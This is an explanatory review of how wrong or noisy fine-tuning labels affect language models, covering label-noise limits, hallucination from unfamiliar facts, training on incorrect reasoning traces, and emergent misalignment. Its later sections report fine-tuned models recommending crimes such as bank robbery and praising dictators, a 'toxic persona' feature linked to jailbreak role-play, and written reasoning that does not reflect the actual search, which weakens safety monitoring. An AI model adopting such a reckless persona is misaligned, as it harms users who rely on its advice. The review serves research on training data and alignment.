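The results on PIQA match the theory closely. The model lost under 3 points at 37% noise, fell to the level of guessing at exactly 50%, and gave the wrong answer about three times out of four at 63%. It had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones well, but it was choosing the wrong ones. Above 50% noise, the smaller, less capable models were wrong less often. The one with 250 million parameters scored 46.3%, and the one with 80 million, which had learned almost nothing about PIQA even from clean labels, stayed near 51%.

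On the tests with four or five options, 63% noise is still below the limit, and accuracy did not collapse. But it fell by 10 to 17 points, where the theory for unlimited data predicts no loss. Repeated training on the same examples probably explains part of this. PubMedQA has only 450 training examples, so the 200 training steps went through them about 28 times, often enough that a model could memorise individual errors. Accuracy on PubMedQA fell by 15 points at 37% noise. In a separate experiment on ARC, training the mid-sized model five times as long on 63% noise lowered its accuracy from 42.3% to 40.1%.

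Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested errors that favoured one wrong option, the one listed directly after the correct answer. On the four-option tests at 63% noise, this option received about 42% of the labels and the correct one only 37%, so a model that matched the labels perfectly would have chosen the wrong option. The 780-million-parameter model still answered 53.0% of ARC and 57.8% of OpenBookQA correctly, not much worse than with evenly spread errors. Answering the question was probably easier for the model to learn than working out the answer and then naming the next option. On PubMedQA, however, where the favoured wrong option had just over half of the labels, accuracy fell to 36.0%. Errors that follow a pattern are most damaging when the model can easily learn the pattern.

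Real annotators' errors don't exactly fit either pattern. Ghiasvand and colleagues used comments that crowd workers had labelled as personal attacks or not, keeping only the labels from the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. A model trained on all of these labels reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for a model trained on the reference labels.

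### The break-even noise rate

All the losses above are relative to clean labels. Someone whose only choice is between training on a noisy dataset and leaving the model alone needs to know the break-even noise rate, at which the fine-tuned model scores the same as the untuned one:

$$A_{\text{noisy}}(e^*) = A_{\text{untuned}}$$

Fine-tuning on a dataset is better than not fine-tuning only if the dataset's error rate is below the break-even rate $e^*$. If clean training would add $G$ points of accuracy and each percentage point of noise removes $s$ points, then $e^* = G/s$. For example, if clean training would add 10 points and each percentage point of noise removes half a point, the break-even rate is 20%. This is only a rough guide, because accuracy doesn't fall in a straight line in practice, but it shows that the break-even rate depends on how much the model could gain from clean training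 as well as on the noise. A model with little left to learn has a low break-even rate even if it tolerates errors well.

The experiments of Luo and colleagues from 2024 show how far apart two tasks can be. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B's fall from 65.3% to 59.5% at 30% noise continued to 47.5% at 50% and 37.3% at 70%. On FPB, which asks about the sentiment of financial text, the same model rose from 75.5% to 79.7% at 30% noise, then dropped to 58.4% and 34.9%. Drawing straight lines between the measured points gives these approximate break-even rates for the three models they tested:

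| Dataset | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 30% | below 30% | below 30% |
| ARC (school science) | below 30% | below 30% | below 30% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 38% | below 30% | below 30% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 54% | below 30% | below 30% |
| FPB (financial sentiment) | 60% | 34% | 34% |

"Below 30%" may mean that no break-even rate exists, since Luo and colleagues had no clean-data control and correct labels might also have lowered the scores. The smallest model has the highest break-even rates, mostly because it started with lower scores. On FPB it scored only 39.9% before fine-tuning, and even training with 50% noise raised that by almost 10 points. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, by contrast, GPT-4o was nearly perfect on the test questions before fine-tuning, and 10% incorrect data was enough to make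 it worse.

A break-even rate can also be high because the untuned model didn't know the answer format. Of the nine combinations of model and task in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise*, only Qwen2 on sentiment ended up below its untuned score, with a break-even rate of about 35%. GPT-2 and Llama-2 started close to zero on sentiment, so almost any dataset that taught them the format would have improved their scores.

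The theoretical limit for random errors on MMLU's four-option questions is 75% noise, yet Llama 3.1 8B was 18 points below its untuned score at 50% noise. Luo and colleagues do not specify how they produced the wrong labels, which weakens the comparison. If similar questions shared the same wrong answer, the limit would be 50%. But a model that had learned that pattern should score below the 25% of random guessing at 70% noise, and Llama scored 37.3%. Partly systematic errors, memorisation during the two epochs, or sampling the test answers at a high temperature could each explain a result between these two cases. The Flan-T5 experiments are better evidence about the limit because their errors have a known distribution.

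### How many noisy examples replace a clean one

The effect of wrong labels can also be expressed as an equivalent loss of clean data. Khan and Misri trained their message-sorting model on clean subsets of different sizes and on larger sets with errors. The untuned model scored 69.4%. With clean labels, it reached 74.3% after training on 143 examples, 79.8% on 564, 84.8% on 1,413 and 86.9% on all 2,818. Khan and Misri fitted a smooth curve to these results and used it to estimate how many clean examples would have given the same accuracy as each set with errors.

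| Training set | Accuracy | Equivalent clean examples | Clean examples per noisy one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,818 examples, 20% random errors | 83.5% | 1,098 | 0.39 |
| 1,413 examples, 20% random errors | 79.7% | 481 | 0.34 |
| 2,818 examples, 20% confusable errors | 79.4% | 455 | 0.16 |

At this noise rate, one clean example was as useful as about 2.6 examples with random errors, or 6.2 with errors that named the most easily confused option.

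These ratios are far below 0.80, the value they would have if the wrong examples had no effect. The first dataset in the table still contained 2,270 correct examples. A clean set of 2,108 reached 87.0%, the same as the full clean pool, so removing the wrong examples would have restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Each random error cancelled the benefit of roughly two correct examples, and each confusable error cancelled the benefit of more than three.

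The number of noisy examples needed to match one clean example also depends on the noise rate. With 10% random errors, accuracy was 0.2 points below the clean result, with a confidence interval from a 1.7-point loss to a 1.4-point gain, so those examples may have been almost as useful as clean ones. The number also depends on where the developer is on the learning curve. Near the top, the curve is almost flat, so a small change in accuracy corresponds to a great many examples. Each noisy result comes from a single run, and Khan and Misri trust only the order of magnitude.

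If clean labels cost twice as much as noisy ones with a 20% random error rate, the clean labels are the better purchase, because one of them improves accuracy as much as 2.6 noisy ones. At four times the price, the noisy labels are the better purchase, but only for a modest accuracy target. In Khan and Misri's experiments, the model needed about 860 clean examples or 2,150 noisy ones to reach 82% accuracy. About 1,230 clean examples were enough for 84%, which the model did not reach with any number of noisy examples they tried.

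Pretraining reduces the accuracy a model loses to wrong labels. At 40% random label noise, the pretrained model lost 8.7 points of accuracy, while a simple classifier that counts words and letter sequences, trained on the same data, lost 19.5.

### When the test labels are wrong

Errors in the test set put a ceiling on every one of these measurements. A perfect model cannot score above the share of test labels that are correct. An imperfect one can gain or lose from them, depending on whether its own mistakes happen to match. On a test with two options, a true accuracy $A$ and a share $t$ of wrong test labels give

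$$A_{\text{measured}} = A(1-t) + (1-A)t$$

provided that the model's mistakes and the test's mistakes are unrelated. With 10% wrong test labels, a model that is really 90% accurate scores 82%, and one that is 80% accurate scores 74%. A real loss of 10 points looks like a loss of 8. Errors in the test therefore tend to hide the damage done by errors in training.

Khan and Misri had a second language model, from a different family, label their 1,065 test items. It disagreed with the reference label on 37 of them, or 3.5%. If the reference was wrong each time, a model that answered every item correctly would score 96.5%. Yet their fitted learning curve levels off at 99.9%, which illustrates how little such extrapolations can be trusted. The fine-tuned model erred on 39.9% of the disputed items and 12.2% of the rest, so disputed items account for about a ninth of its errors. Accepting either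 label as correct raised its accuracy only from 86.9% to 88.0%, and most of the other errors are probably real.

The disagreement rate, 3.5%, is also a crude estimate of the noise left in the training data, which came from the same source. At that rate, interpolation between the runs gives an accuracy loss of 0.1 points if the errors are random and 1.3 points if they are confusable. In the 33 disputes on questions with a list of options, the second labeller chose the most confusable option 16 times, compared with about 9 expected if the choices were spread evenly among the wrong options, so the real errors seem to lie between the two simulations. Both labellers could also have made the same mistakes, which neither estimate includes.

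### Correct facts the model did not know

Fine-tuning on a dataset with no wrong labels can still make a model less accurate. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested an old suspicion that training a model to state facts it has never learned teaches it to make things up. Training on an unfamiliar fact is much the same as training on a falsehood, because both raise the probability of an answer for which the model has little basis.

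The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, recording its most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. A fact counted as highly known if the most probable answer was always correct, maybe known if it was sometimes correct, and weakly known if only random samples ever contained the right answer. If the correct answer never appeared, the fact was unknown. They then trained the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test asked about facts that were not in the training data, so a lower score meant that the model had become worse at using knowledge it already had, which they took as a sign of hallucination.

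| Facts in the training data | Test accuracy, stopped at the best point | Test accuracy after 50 epochs | Accuracy on highly known facts after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones. When accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy at this stage. They did harm only with further training. After 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, the model could answer only 55.8% of the questions it had once answered correctly every time.

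A linear equation describes the results well. If $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the dataset that consist of known and unknown facts the model has already learned to reproduce, then

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

which accounts for 86% of the variation. Take a dataset that is half known and half unknown. Once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the others, the equation gives about 40.5%. Learning the rest as well brings it down to about 36.4%, slightly below where it started. The effect was smaller but in the same direction on questions about types of fact that were absent from the training data.

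Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts prevents most of this accuracy loss, but neither helps a developer who wants the model to learn those facts. Training on maybe-known facts gave the best score, which suggests that developers should not keep only the facts the model is most certain about. An audit that checks every label against an encyclopaedia would not detect the problem, because the labels are correct.

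*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two later studies of what the model learns from such examples. Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, its reply imitates the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its training data. On this account, the model learns a general habit for answering unfamiliar questions, and the habit depends on what the labels look like. In 2025 Sun and colleagues found that learning a new fact made the words of its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts.

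It is less clear how far the result extends beyond short factual questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* notes that the earlier work mostly used such questions and mixed several types of knowledge in one training set, and it separates these types in its own experiments. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes the view behind this research, that models gain most of their knowledge in pretraining and fine-tuning mainly teaches them to extract and apply it.

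## Training on reasoning that reaches the wrong answer

To teach a model to reason, developers often have a stronger teacher model write out solutions and then fine-tune a smaller student model on them. Each label consists of step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, and a final answer. Developers usually discard every trace whose final answer is wrong. Some studies find that these discarded traces train a student almost as well as the ones developers keep, while others find that faulty reasoning seriously harms the student. Most of this disagreement arises because the studies used different kinds of errors and made different comparisons.

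### Why a wrong solution can still teach

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of calculating the product 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004. Each fraction simplifies to (n+1)/n, so almost everything cancels and the answer is 502. In one incorrect trace, the teacher uses this pattern and cancels the terms correctly, but numbers the fractions from 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2.

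The later steps correctly derive 503/2 from the wrong numbering, so they still teach the student how to cancel terms. Traces in this dataset average about 1,300 tokens, and only the few tokens with the wrong numbering teach something false, whereas a wrong one-word label has no correct part to learn from.

### Correct and incorrect traces compared

Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to generate 16 traces for each of 3,000 competition-style mathematics problems. An automatic checker compared the final answers with the answer key and split the 48,000 traces into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect ones. The team then fine-tuned one copy of each student on the correct traces and another on the incorrect ones, for three epochs. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and on three others, which cover general knowledge, graduate-level science and programming.

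| Student | Maths: untuned | Maths: correct traces | Maths: incorrect traces | Other: untuned | Other: correct traces | Other: incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 17.1 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 27.4 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 23.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 31.3 |

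On mathematics, the student models trained on incorrect traces averaged 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct traces, and 94.7% of their gain over the untuned models. These averages include runs with a second, probability-based loss. Llama achieved the smallest share of the gain, about 79% in the runs shown here. The pattern held with a Google model as the teacher, with much longer traces from Qwen3-4B, and with training on science questions instead of mathematics.

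The comparison slightly favours the incorrect traces. There were 16% more of them, so the students given them trained for longer. Hard problems also produce more wrong answers, so the incorrect set contained more traces on hard problems. A stricter test would use one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem.

The students also improved on the training problems. Qwen3-4B solved about 13% of them before fine-tuning, 36.4% after training on correct traces and 34.6% after training on traces that all ended in wrong answers. If it had memorised those wrong answers, its score would have fallen towards zero. Three epochs were probably too few for it to memorise them, and the teacher's 16 attempts at a problem could also end in different wrong answers, leaving no single one to copy.

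### Adding incorrect traces to a small correct set

Adding incorrect traces may help a developer who has few correct ones. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 512 correct traces, and the model scored 20.4% on the mathematics benchmarks. Adding five incorrect traces for each correct one raised accuracy to 26.4%, about the same as training on all 22,222 correct traces. The benefit was smaller when they started with more correct traces.

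Extra training could explain part of this gain. Every run lasted 15 epochs, so at 128 traces per step, training took 60 steps on the 512 correct traces and 360 on the mixture. The researchers did not train on the correct traces alone for 360 steps, which would have taken 90 epochs. The shrinking benefit doesn't settle whether extra training contributed, because a larger correct set also brings more steps. The result shows that adding the incorrect traces did no harm here, but not how much of the improvement came from their content.

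*Hint Tuning* (2026) has a similar problem. Training on all 1,000 collected traces gave 50.0% on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, while training on only the 421 traces with correct answers gave 43.3%, a difference of two problems. On a second competition, HMMT25, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%. However, the unfiltered set was more than twice as large. The paper's explanation is that filtering by answer mostly removes long, exploratory traces on difficult problems. If so, filtering this way removes the examples most relevant to hard questions along with the errors.

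### What a student learns apart from the content

Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn how to reason at length, which includes breaking a problem down, carrying results forward and checking them. On this view, the student already has most of the knowledge it needs and learns to organise it. In one test, they trained larger Qwen3 models only on problems that the models already solved at least seven times out of eight. Accuracy on the benchmarks rose about as much as after training on randomly chosen problems. The variety of problems also mattered little, as training on many traces for each of 500 problems worked as well as training on a few traces for each of 16,000.

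The style of the writing also matters. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written solutions with traces from Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, and sorted the traces by whether the final answer was correct. The tests were GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), MBPP (short programming tasks) and Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target. Each score is the highest that a student reached during training, so the scores somewhat overstate every student's performance.

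| Task | Student | Human-written | Teacher, correct answer | Teacher, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 29 | 26 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 49 | 43 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 47 | 45 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | none | 36 | 16 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | none | 38 | 21 |
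| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | 34 | 18 |

In every row of the table that includes human-written solutions, training on the teacher's wrong traces gave higher accuracy than training on the human solutions. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to the traces being closer to what the student would write itself. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B's initial loss was 0.86 on the human solutions, 0.57 on the teacher's correct traces and 0.58 on its wrong ones. When the teacher paraphrased the human solutions without changing their content, accuracy rose from 17% to 20%, and a 9-billion-parameter student gained 7 points. This agrees with the finding that training on GSM8K's original solutions made Qwen3-4B worse at problems it could already solve.

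Resemblance may not be the whole explanation. Paraphrasing lowered perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the student finds the text, only from 4.00 to 3.87. In the paper's printed example, the paraphrase also adds a fixed closing line with the final answer, so part of the gain could come from a clearer format. Comparing the teacher's correct and wrong traces is the fair way to test the effect of the errors themselves, because the two sets share a style. Students trained on the wrong traces scored about the same on GSM8K, up to 6 points lower on MATH and MBPP, and 16 to 20 points lower on Countdown.

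Examples with wrong answers can still teach a model a useful format. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on eight three-line examples with false sums such as 655 + 115 = 26. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, with a reward for each correct final answer. The model then solved 69.3% of the test problems in at least one of two attempts, compared with 35.0% after reinforcement learning alone. Eight examples with true sums led to 60.9%. False sums are unlikely to work better than true ones, so gaps of eight points between these runs may be due to chance, but the improvement over reinforcement learning alone is far larger.

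In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case, in which the trace has nothing to do with the problem. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each trace recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, and was followed by the correct path. In the "swapped" dataset, every maze kept its correct path but had the trace of a different maze. Models trained on one type of maze solved 10.0% of new mazes of that type when trained on paths alone, 79.9% with the right traces and 83.3% with swapped ones. For another type, the figures were 56.2% with the right traces and 89.1% with swapped ones.

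Those models had no pretraining, and their final answers were always correct, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary SFT on wrong answers. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, and consider the results largely consistent with the earlier ones, because training on swapped traces still brought a large gain over the untuned model. The model trained on paths alone is a better comparison. On the type of maze used in training, it solved 99.7%, compared with 98.0% for the model trained on swapped traces and 100.0% for the one trained on the right traces. On mazes with longer corridors, the figures were 78.2%, 76.6% and 99.3%. Swapped traces were worse than the right ones on all five types of maze, and worse than no trace on four. The pretrained model therefore benefited from the content of the traces when the mazes were less familiar, but irrelevant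 traces added almost nothing to training on paths alone.

### When faulty reasoning does harm

Wrong traces were least useful on Countdown, perhaps because they never show a successful search. In one puzzle, the goal is to make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. A correct trace finds 86 − 50 + 63 − 42, while a wrong one ends with 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which equals 31. A wrong solution to a school mathematics problem often contains most of the right method, but in Countdown the whole problem is finding the right combination. Wrong traces can still teach the rules and the answer format, which may be why student models that solved none of the puzzles before fine-tuning solved 16% to 21% afterwards.

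Chandra and colleagues also asked the teacher for solutions that were flawed throughout. In one, the teacher calculates how many lemons are needed for some lemonade and needlessly multiplies by the square root of 24. They mixed these solutions with the teacher's correct traces on MATH and trained Gemma-2-2B. Its accuracy fell from 23% with only correct traces to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8% as the flawed share rose to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The untuned model scored 12%, so training only on flawed solutions left it worse than before. The flawed traces resembled the student's own writing as closely as the correct ones did, with a starting loss of 0.59, but this familiar style did not make up for the bad reasoning. Training on the teacher's genuine attempts that reached wrong answers gave 19%.

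Misra and colleagues controlled the errors more tightly. Their program inserted a mistake, such as a wrong operator, a skipped step or an unexplained number, into solutions from GSM8K and recalculated everything after it. After fine-tuning on correct solutions, OLMo-2-1B solved 43.6% of the test problems in at least one of two attempts. When every solution was corrupted, the average fell to 13.8%, below the 22.0% the untuned model solved in a single attempt. An error in the first equation did more harm than one in the last.

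The researchers also varied the working and the final answer separately. Correct working followed by a wrong answer did the most damage, and faulty working followed by the correct answer did the least. This makes sense because the test checks only the final answer, and correct working with a wrong answer teaches the student to give an answer that doesn't follow from its own steps. Reinforcement learning on correct problems then reversed much of the damage, bringing the average at every level of corruption to within half a point of the 60.7% that followed SFT on correct traces.

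Misra and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both trained students entirely on wrong answers, but their results may differ because of the kinds of mistakes and the length of the solutions. In each of Misra and colleagues' fully corrupted datasets, every trace had the same type of mistake in the same position, which a student can learn as a rule, like any other systematic error. The mistakes that Qwen3-4B made on its own varied in kind and position, so no single one was repeated as often. GSM8K solutions are also short, so one bad equation and its consequences make up a large part of the label. Neither study varied these factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

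### Right answers with faulty steps

A trace can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In one problem from MetaMathQA, a large set of synthetic mathematics solutions, a man takes two large antacid tablets and an unknown number of small ones. The solution includes the zinc from only one of the large tablets, gets 3.67 small tablets, and rounds down to 3. Because 3 is the correct answer, a check of the final answer would miss the error.

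Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntroCoT*, tried to remove such traces. They cut each trace into five segments at points where a large model was uncertain about the next token. A small model then received the problem with progressively more of the trace and tried eight times to finish the solution from each point. The researchers kept the trace only if the share of correct answers never fell as more of it was revealed. This reduced NuminaMath, another large collection, from 859,000 traces to 480,000, and MetaMathQA from 395,000 to 344,000. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose in all four combinations of student and dataset:

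| Student | Dataset | All traces | Filtered traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MetaMathQA | 25.9 | 28.3 |
| | NuminaMath | 32.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MetaMathQA | 25.2 | 27.6 |
| | NuminaMath | 40.9 | 46.1 |

The filtered sets were smaller and the number of epochs was the same, so extra training cannot explain the gains. When Li and colleagues cut the traces at random points instead, the filter brought little or no improvement, which suggests that the choice of traces to remove matters. But they did not train on a random subset of the same size or on the rejected traces alone. The filter also left out problems that the small model never solved, so the gains could come partly from an easier mix of problems. With only eight attempts per point, the filter must also have rejected some sound traces by chance. The experiment supports the claim that faulty steps do harm, but it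 doesn't measure how much harm they do.

*EntroCoT* and the results of Yu and colleagues can both be right, because checking the final answer is a poor test of the reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read small samples of traces from Gemma and a Qwen model. They found faulty reasoning in 4 of 10 correct-answer traces from Gemma and 2 of 10 from Qwen, while 6 of 10 wrong-answer traces from Gemma and 7 of 10 from Qwen had only minor problems. If the same is true of Yu and colleagues' data, their "correct" and "incorrect" sets both mixed good and bad steps, which would help explain why the students performed so similarly. A developer might then gain little by discarding wrong answers but more by discarding bad steps. No one has tested this directly by sorting the same traces by final answer and by quality of steps, then training on equal numbers of each.

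### Limits of the evidence

The encouraging results apply to reasoning that a capable teacher model produced while trying to solve the problem correctly. Yu and colleagues say that many of their incorrect traces were nearly correct, with a late arithmetic or indexing error, and that their conclusion may not hold when the reasoning breaks down completely. Their student models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the tasks had answers that a program could check. The reasoning behind a wrong diagnosis or legal opinion may not contain as much correct work.

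Accuracy was also the main outcome in all of this work. Yu, Chandra, Misra, Li, Valmeekam and their colleagues did not test whether the students still refused harmful requests or became misaligned, so a student that kept its accuracy could have changed in other ways. In the maze experiments, models trained from scratch on swapped traces often found the correct path, but none of their written reasoning was a valid search of the maze they were given. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore warn against relying on a model's written reasoning to monitor its safety.

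## How wrong answers lead to misbehaviour on unrelated questions

Fine-tuning on wrong answers can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Accuracy tests can miss this effect, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported it in February 2025, and *Nature* published the study in 2026. Later experiments produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice, false trivia or wrong arithmetic.

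### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The data did not identify the flaws, and according to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* released with the study, the team had removed all comments and searched the code for words connected with security. The fine-tuned model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates of such answers as 20% on eight questions selected by Betley and colleagues and 6% on 48 questions they had preregistered.

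Other training sets helped to narrow down the cause:

| Fine-tuning data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code in reply to ordinary requests | Broad misalignment |
| Secure code | No broad misalignment |
| The same insecure code, requested for teaching | Broad misalignment largely disappears |
| Helpful answers to harmful requests | The model accepts harmful requests but otherwise behaves very differently from the insecure-code model |
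| Number sequences with sinister associations | Misalignment |
| Ordinary number sequences | No misalignment |

The teaching version changed only the users' messages, which now asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Since the code was identical, the code alone cannot have caused the misalignment. Betley and colleagues concluded that the model generalises from the malice that an answer implies. It is malicious to slip a flaw into a beginner's program without a warning, but not to give a teacher the flawed example they asked for. One of *Nature*'s referees proposed instead that the mention of teaching is just a strong harmless cue that outweighs everything else, and the control doesn't show which explanation is right.

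### Bad advice in eight fields

The effect had been found only with code and number sequences, so it could have been specific to those datasets. Wang and colleagues tested it with their correct, subtly incorrect and obviously incorrect answers, which cover eight fields from car maintenance to mathematics. Training on any of the incorrect sets made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the correct sets did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

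The advice sets all had effects of similar size, larger than that of insecure code. Subtly incorrect answers did slightly more harm on average than obviously incorrect ones. Part of this difference could come from the rubric, which does not count absurd answers as misaligned. Still, removing only the obvious errors would leave in the answers that do at least as much damage.

The version of GPT-4o without refusal training became about as misaligned as the standard one, so wrong answers do more than erase safety training. Betley and colleagues reached the same conclusion from models with no assistant training, but had to test those models with code templates, which resemble the training data.

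GPT-4o wrote the incorrect answers because it was instructed to, so the fine-tuned model might have learned from some trace of that instruction rather than from the errors themselves. To check, Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model received scores but no text to copy, and it also became misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy".

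### Why a broad persona lowers the loss on narrow data

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations, the numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. People can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. This dictionary had 2.1 million features, which the autoencoder had learned from part of GPT-4o's pretraining text. The comparison had four steps:

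1. Run the model on the test questions before and after fine-tuning, and record each feature's average activation.
2. Rank the features by how much their activation rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o and subtract it from those of the misaligned models, to see whether behaviour changes. This is called steering.
4. Read the texts that most strongly activate the ten features with the largest effect.

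The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by asking it to play such a character. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The rise in its activation separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from all the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. Obviously incorrect data tended to activate the sarcasm features, while subtly incorrect data activated one for understatement, so different datasets lead to somewhat different characters.

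In pretraining, the model learned to continue text by many kinds of author, some of them reckless or cruel. When it is fine-tuned on bad car advice, writing more like those authors lowers the loss because it makes such advice more probable. It also makes bad advice about medicine and marriage more probable, and a dataset that is only about cars does not penalise that. Learning to give bad advice only about cars would lower the loss too, but Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that training reaches the broad solution more easily.

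A simple model makes the argument more precise. Suppose the model's answers are a mixture of what different characters would say, where character $k$ has weight $\pi_k$ and gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $p_k(y \mid x)$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, p_k(y \mid x)$$

If fine-tuning updated the weights by Bayes' rule, the odds of a reckless character $R$ against a careful one $C$ after $n$ examples would be

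$$\frac{\pi'_R}{\pi'_C} = \frac{\pi_R}{\pi_C}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_R(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_C(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Suppose the reckless character starts with a probability of one in a thousand and is three times as likely as the careful character to give each bad answer. Seven examples multiply its odds by $3^7 = 2187$, making it more than twice as likely as the careful character. If a teacher has asked for insecure code, a careful character would also supply it, so each ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. This would explain the result of the teaching control. Real fine-tuning changes the model's weights in small gradient steps and needs far more than seven examples, so the formula describes only the direction of the change.

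### Testing whether the persona was there beforehand

Nadaf calls this the inference account. Under the rival accumulation account, fine-tuning uses no such character. It changes whichever weights help with the narrow task, and this causes misalignment as a side effect because some of those weights also affect other behaviour. If the inference account is right, the relevant structure should exist before any training on bad data.

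To look for it, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as careful. The answers were identical token for token, so any difference in the activations had to come from the description. Each of four subject areas yielded four directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions, and the sets from different areas overlapped about 657 times as much as random sets would. Nadaf fixed a shared set of directions in advance and then intervened on it:

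| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad data | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Equally many random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Persona directions added to the untuned model | up to 45.4% |
| A random direction of equal size added | none |

These results favour the inference account, but with reservations. Removing the directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour found in the training data, so the intervention may have left the model unable to represent any bad adviser. Adding directions derived from descriptions of a reckless speaker could be expected to produce reckless answers anyway. When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third, so something else may sustain the rest.

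Nadaf also failed to reproduce the result of the teaching control in this model's answers. Versions fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions fine-tuned on the same code presented as teaching material. The expected difference appeared only in the first training step, where it was about 7% as large as the effect the two datasets shared. There is good evidence that a persona direction in this model can carry misalignment, but much less evidence that the model infers the author's intention.

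### Training a model against its own beliefs

Real fine-tuning data rarely contains deliberately bad advice. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on harmless falsehoods can also cause misbehaviour on unrelated questions, and whether it matters if the falsehoods contradict the model's existing beliefs. They measured those beliefs by the probability the model gave to each option in a multiple-choice question, and with a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations.

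The model wrote its own wrong answers to school mathematics problems, trivia, cooking questions and questions about the rules of sports. It then rewrote each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated every version for wrongness from 1 to 10:

| Rating | Description for mathematics |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Essentially correct, with at most a careless slip |
| 3–4 | One step wrong in substance |
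| 5–6 | Part of the problem misunderstood |
| 7–8 | Wrong through most of the solution |
| 9–10 | Nonsensical, with an absurd final answer |

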